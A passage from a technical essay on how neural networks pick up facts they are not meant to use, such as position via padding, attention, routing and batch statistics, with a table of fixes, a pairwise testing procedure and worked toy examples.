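$$a(L) \approx \frac{1}{0.82 + 0.022\,(L-1)},$$

which gives 0.94 at length 12 and 0.54 at length 48.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) analyzes an attention head that can use position but not content. With a relative position encoding, the head can apply a rule such as "attend to the previous token" at any length. It can't do the same for copying the first half of a text into the second, because the distance to the right token grows with the text. Without a position encoding, the head gives every token the same score, so it can't select one. Models that succeed without position encodings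 must therefore use content or several layers working together, so Han and colleagues place addition and sorting outside their main theorem.

A model can solve the delayed copying task without a rule tied to a particular distance, by using the special tokens that mark what to copy and where to paste it. RoPE may make a distance-specific rule easier to learn, but such a rule would fail at new delays.

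No encoding was best overall in the widest comparison either. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) combined nine encodings with three model sizes, trained each combination five times on inputs up to size 32, and tested it on inputs up to size 256. Sine and cosine encodings worked for looking up an item by its number, provided the range of numbers was limited. Relative encodings worked for finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed.

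Altabaa and colleagues found that only a model with a BOS token and no position codes could track brackets nested to any depth. This task requires counting, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof shows how a mask and a BOS token make counting possible. But training usually failed to find this solution. The model succeeded in only one of five training runs, at one of the three sizes.

### What each fix closes

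Designers who want to remove an unintended channel have several options, and each works on only part of the network.

| Fix | Channel it closes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular padding | Image borders | Joins opposite edges, with a seam in most photographs | Downsampling, and clues in the picture |
| Symmetric padding | Markers that zeros create on a blank image | Can be slower than zero padding | Mirrored content near the border |
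| Full convolution | Loss of responses at the edge | Larger feature maps | Biases and backgrounds that aren't black |
| Random padding | The exact alignment of border and content | Moves the features by a pixel or so | The approximate position of the border |
| Anti-aliased downsampling | Most of the dependence on the coarser grid | Extra filtering and some lost detail | Borders, and a small remainder |
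| Normalization within one example | Other examples in the batch | The noise that can limit overfitting | Exchange within the example |
| Routing by a fixed threshold | Competition between tokens | Uneven use of the experts | Anything the token's own vector reveals |

The row of eight pixels from the proofs shows what anti-aliasing can do. The pattern 3, 1 gave a global maximum of 3, 1 and 3 as it moved right by zero, one and two pixels and the network kept every second value. Suppose the network first replaces each value with a quarter of its left neighbor, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbor:

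| Input | Smoothed, then every second value | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1.75 0.25 0 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 | 0 0.75 1.25 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 | 0 0 1.75 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The maximum now varies by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3, while the average doesn't vary. Wider smoothing filters reduce the remaining variation but also remove more detail. StyleGAN3 takes this filtering much further, but it takes longer to train.

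Normalization within one example must use only the inputs that each output is allowed to depend on. An image network can usually use the mean over all of a photograph's pixels, because the whole photograph is available at once. A language model must not use the mean over a whole text, because that would give earlier positions information about later tokens. Transformers avoid this by normalizing each token's vector separately.

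Sun and colleagues propose routing by a fixed threshold, which sends a token to an expert whenever the token's score exceeds a stored cutoff. In training, the layer updates the cutoff only after it has routed the current batch, and that batch contributes 0.1 percent of the new value. A token's route can therefore depend on earlier batches but not on later tokens in its own text.

Tokens still compete for places in two cases. The cutoffs are unreliable at the beginning of training, so Sun and colleagues use ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps. At about half a million tokens per step, that is roughly a fifth of their smaller model's training, although pools this large can leak very little per token. The researchers also limit the experts' capacity so the hardware doesn't run out of memory, and tokens compete whenever that limit takes effect.

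Routing still depends on position after this channel is closed. On average, the models activate about one routed expert per token in each layer. With expert choice and a pool of 2k tokens, the first token of a text activated about ten per layer. With fixed thresholds it activated about two, so early tokens got more computation than later ones.

### A procedure for testing

The fixes differ in what they leave open, so designers should test the finished network instead of relying on a list of its parts. The test compares inputs that differ only in the fact the network shouldn't have:

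1. Name the hidden fact and list the inputs that the output may depend on.
2. Create pairs of inputs that agree on everything permitted and differ in the hidden fact.
3. Fix all random choices, and run one input twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
4. Compare the outputs of each pair, then the activations layer by layer, to find where they begin to differ.
5. Add a known leak to a copy of the network and check that the test detects it.

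For future tokens, the permitted inputs at position 3 are the first three tokens. Take a toy model in which each token is a single number. Layer 1 averages every token with those before it, as attention with a causal mask might. Layer 2 subtracts the mean over the whole text. The two test texts differ only in their fourth token:

| Stage | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 0 |
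| After layer 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 3 |
| After layer 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |

The first three values agree after layer 1 and differ after layer 2, so the leak is in layer 2. Inspecting the mask would not have found it, because the mask is correct. If layer 2 instead subtracts the mean of the positions so far, the first three values become 0, 0.5 and 1 in both texts, and the test passes.

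One pair of texts is rarely enough. In the four-token pool used to explain expert choice, the expert takes the tokens with scores of 0.5 and 0.375. Replacing the fourth token changes nothing as long as its new score stays below 0.375, so a tester who tried only such tokens would miss the leak. Testers should try many replacements, including some chosen to change the routing. They should also delete the later tokens, because the model won't have them when it generates text.

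For a leak through the batch, the tester keeps one example fixed and changes its companions, and then the size of the batch. Rounding complicates this test. In the number format bfloat16, whole numbers above 256 are spaced two apart, so

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Software often adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this is faster. An example's output can then change slightly with the batch even if the model's formulas keep the examples separate. A tester can allow for small differences but may then miss a small leak. Software that always adds in the same order lets the tester require identical results, though it may run more slowly.

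A tester can check whether an image network is sensitive to position by moving an object across a uniform background. Moving it by multiples of the network's total stride (32 pixels in ResNet-18) keeps it aligned with the network's downsampled grid, which isolates the effect of the border. Moving it by a single pixel adds the effect of downsampling. The test should include gray or white backgrounds, because a network that uses full convolution can pass on black but fail on gray.

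### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

Testers could also train a probe to predict the hidden fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. The probe may also fail when the information is there, either because the information is in a form it can't decode or because the testers trained it to predict the wrong fact.

Both problems have occurred in tests for position information. Puvvada and colleagues' probes did not find absolute position in models that mix local and global attention, but Dawes and colleagues found relative position in such models. Enouen and Galhotra's mixed model still answered based on position in a tenth of the tests. The failed probes are evidence that these models lack readable information about absolute position, but not that they ignore position altogether.

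With random padding, the border still reveals a pixel's approximate location, even though the probe used by Yang and colleagues no longer recovered it. They interpret the lower probe scores as less position information. But each layer with random padding shifts the features by at most one pixel in each direction. Two such layers at the start of VGG16 therefore shift them by at most two pixels, while each cell of the probe's 28 × 28 map is eight pixels wide.

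A proof of invariance avoids these problems because it covers every possible probe. Let $T$ be a change to the hidden fact, such as moving an object, and let $h$ be the activations. If $h(Tx) = h(x)$ for every input $x$, then for every function $g$

$$g(h(Tx)) = g(h(x)).$$

The function $g$ can be a linear probe, a large network or the rest of the model. None of them can detect the change.

A proof that a quantity is invariant applies only to that quantity. RoPE's scores don't depend at all on the length of the text, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment the attention on the correct token fell as the text grew, so length still affected the output. A proof about the formulas also doesn't rule out rounding or programming errors, so the comparison test is worth running even when a proof exists.

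### Why removing an input may not hide a fact

The simplest way to keep a fact from a network is to remove the input that contains it, but this works only if nothing else reveals the fact. SegFormer has no position codes, but its architecture still reveals position through padded convolutions. The content of a photograph can also reveal position, because sky is usually at the top.

The two routes need different remedies. Let $Z$ be the hidden fact, $X$ the permitted inputs and $Y$ the network's output. If the network has no unintended channel, $Y$ depends on $X$ alone, apart from random choices unrelated to $Z$. The information that the output carries about the hidden fact then satisfies

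$$I(Y; Z) \le I(X; Z).$$

The comparison test checks whether $Y$ depends on anything besides $X$, but it doesn't make the right-hand side small. A network with circular padding and no downsampling can pass every test for border effects and still infer that a patch of sky is near the top of the picture. Similarly, in the X-ray example, deleting the hospital's name from the patient's record leaves the metal token on the scan, and covering the token may leave differences in how each hospital takes its images.

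To reduce $I(X;Z)$, designers have to change the permitted inputs or the data. They can crop pictures at random, cover identifying marks or collect examples in which the hidden fact varies independently of everything else. Such changes can also remove information the task needs. For example, cropping can cut off part of an object.

Sometimes the permitted inputs completely determine the hidden fact. For example, a causal language model is allowed to use all the tokens so far, and counting them gives the current position. The comparison test is impossible here because two texts with the same tokens so far also have the same position. Removing the position codes may make the position harder to compute, but only restricting which tokens the model may use can hide it.

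Sliding-window attention imposes such a restriction. If each token attends to itself and the 127 before it, information moves back at most 127 tokens per layer. In a model with 12 such layers, an output can depend only on the latest 1,525 tokens. Beyond that point, the model can't distinguish position 5,000 from position 50,000 unless it has absolute position codes or the recent text reveals the position. A single layer of global attention removes this guarantee.
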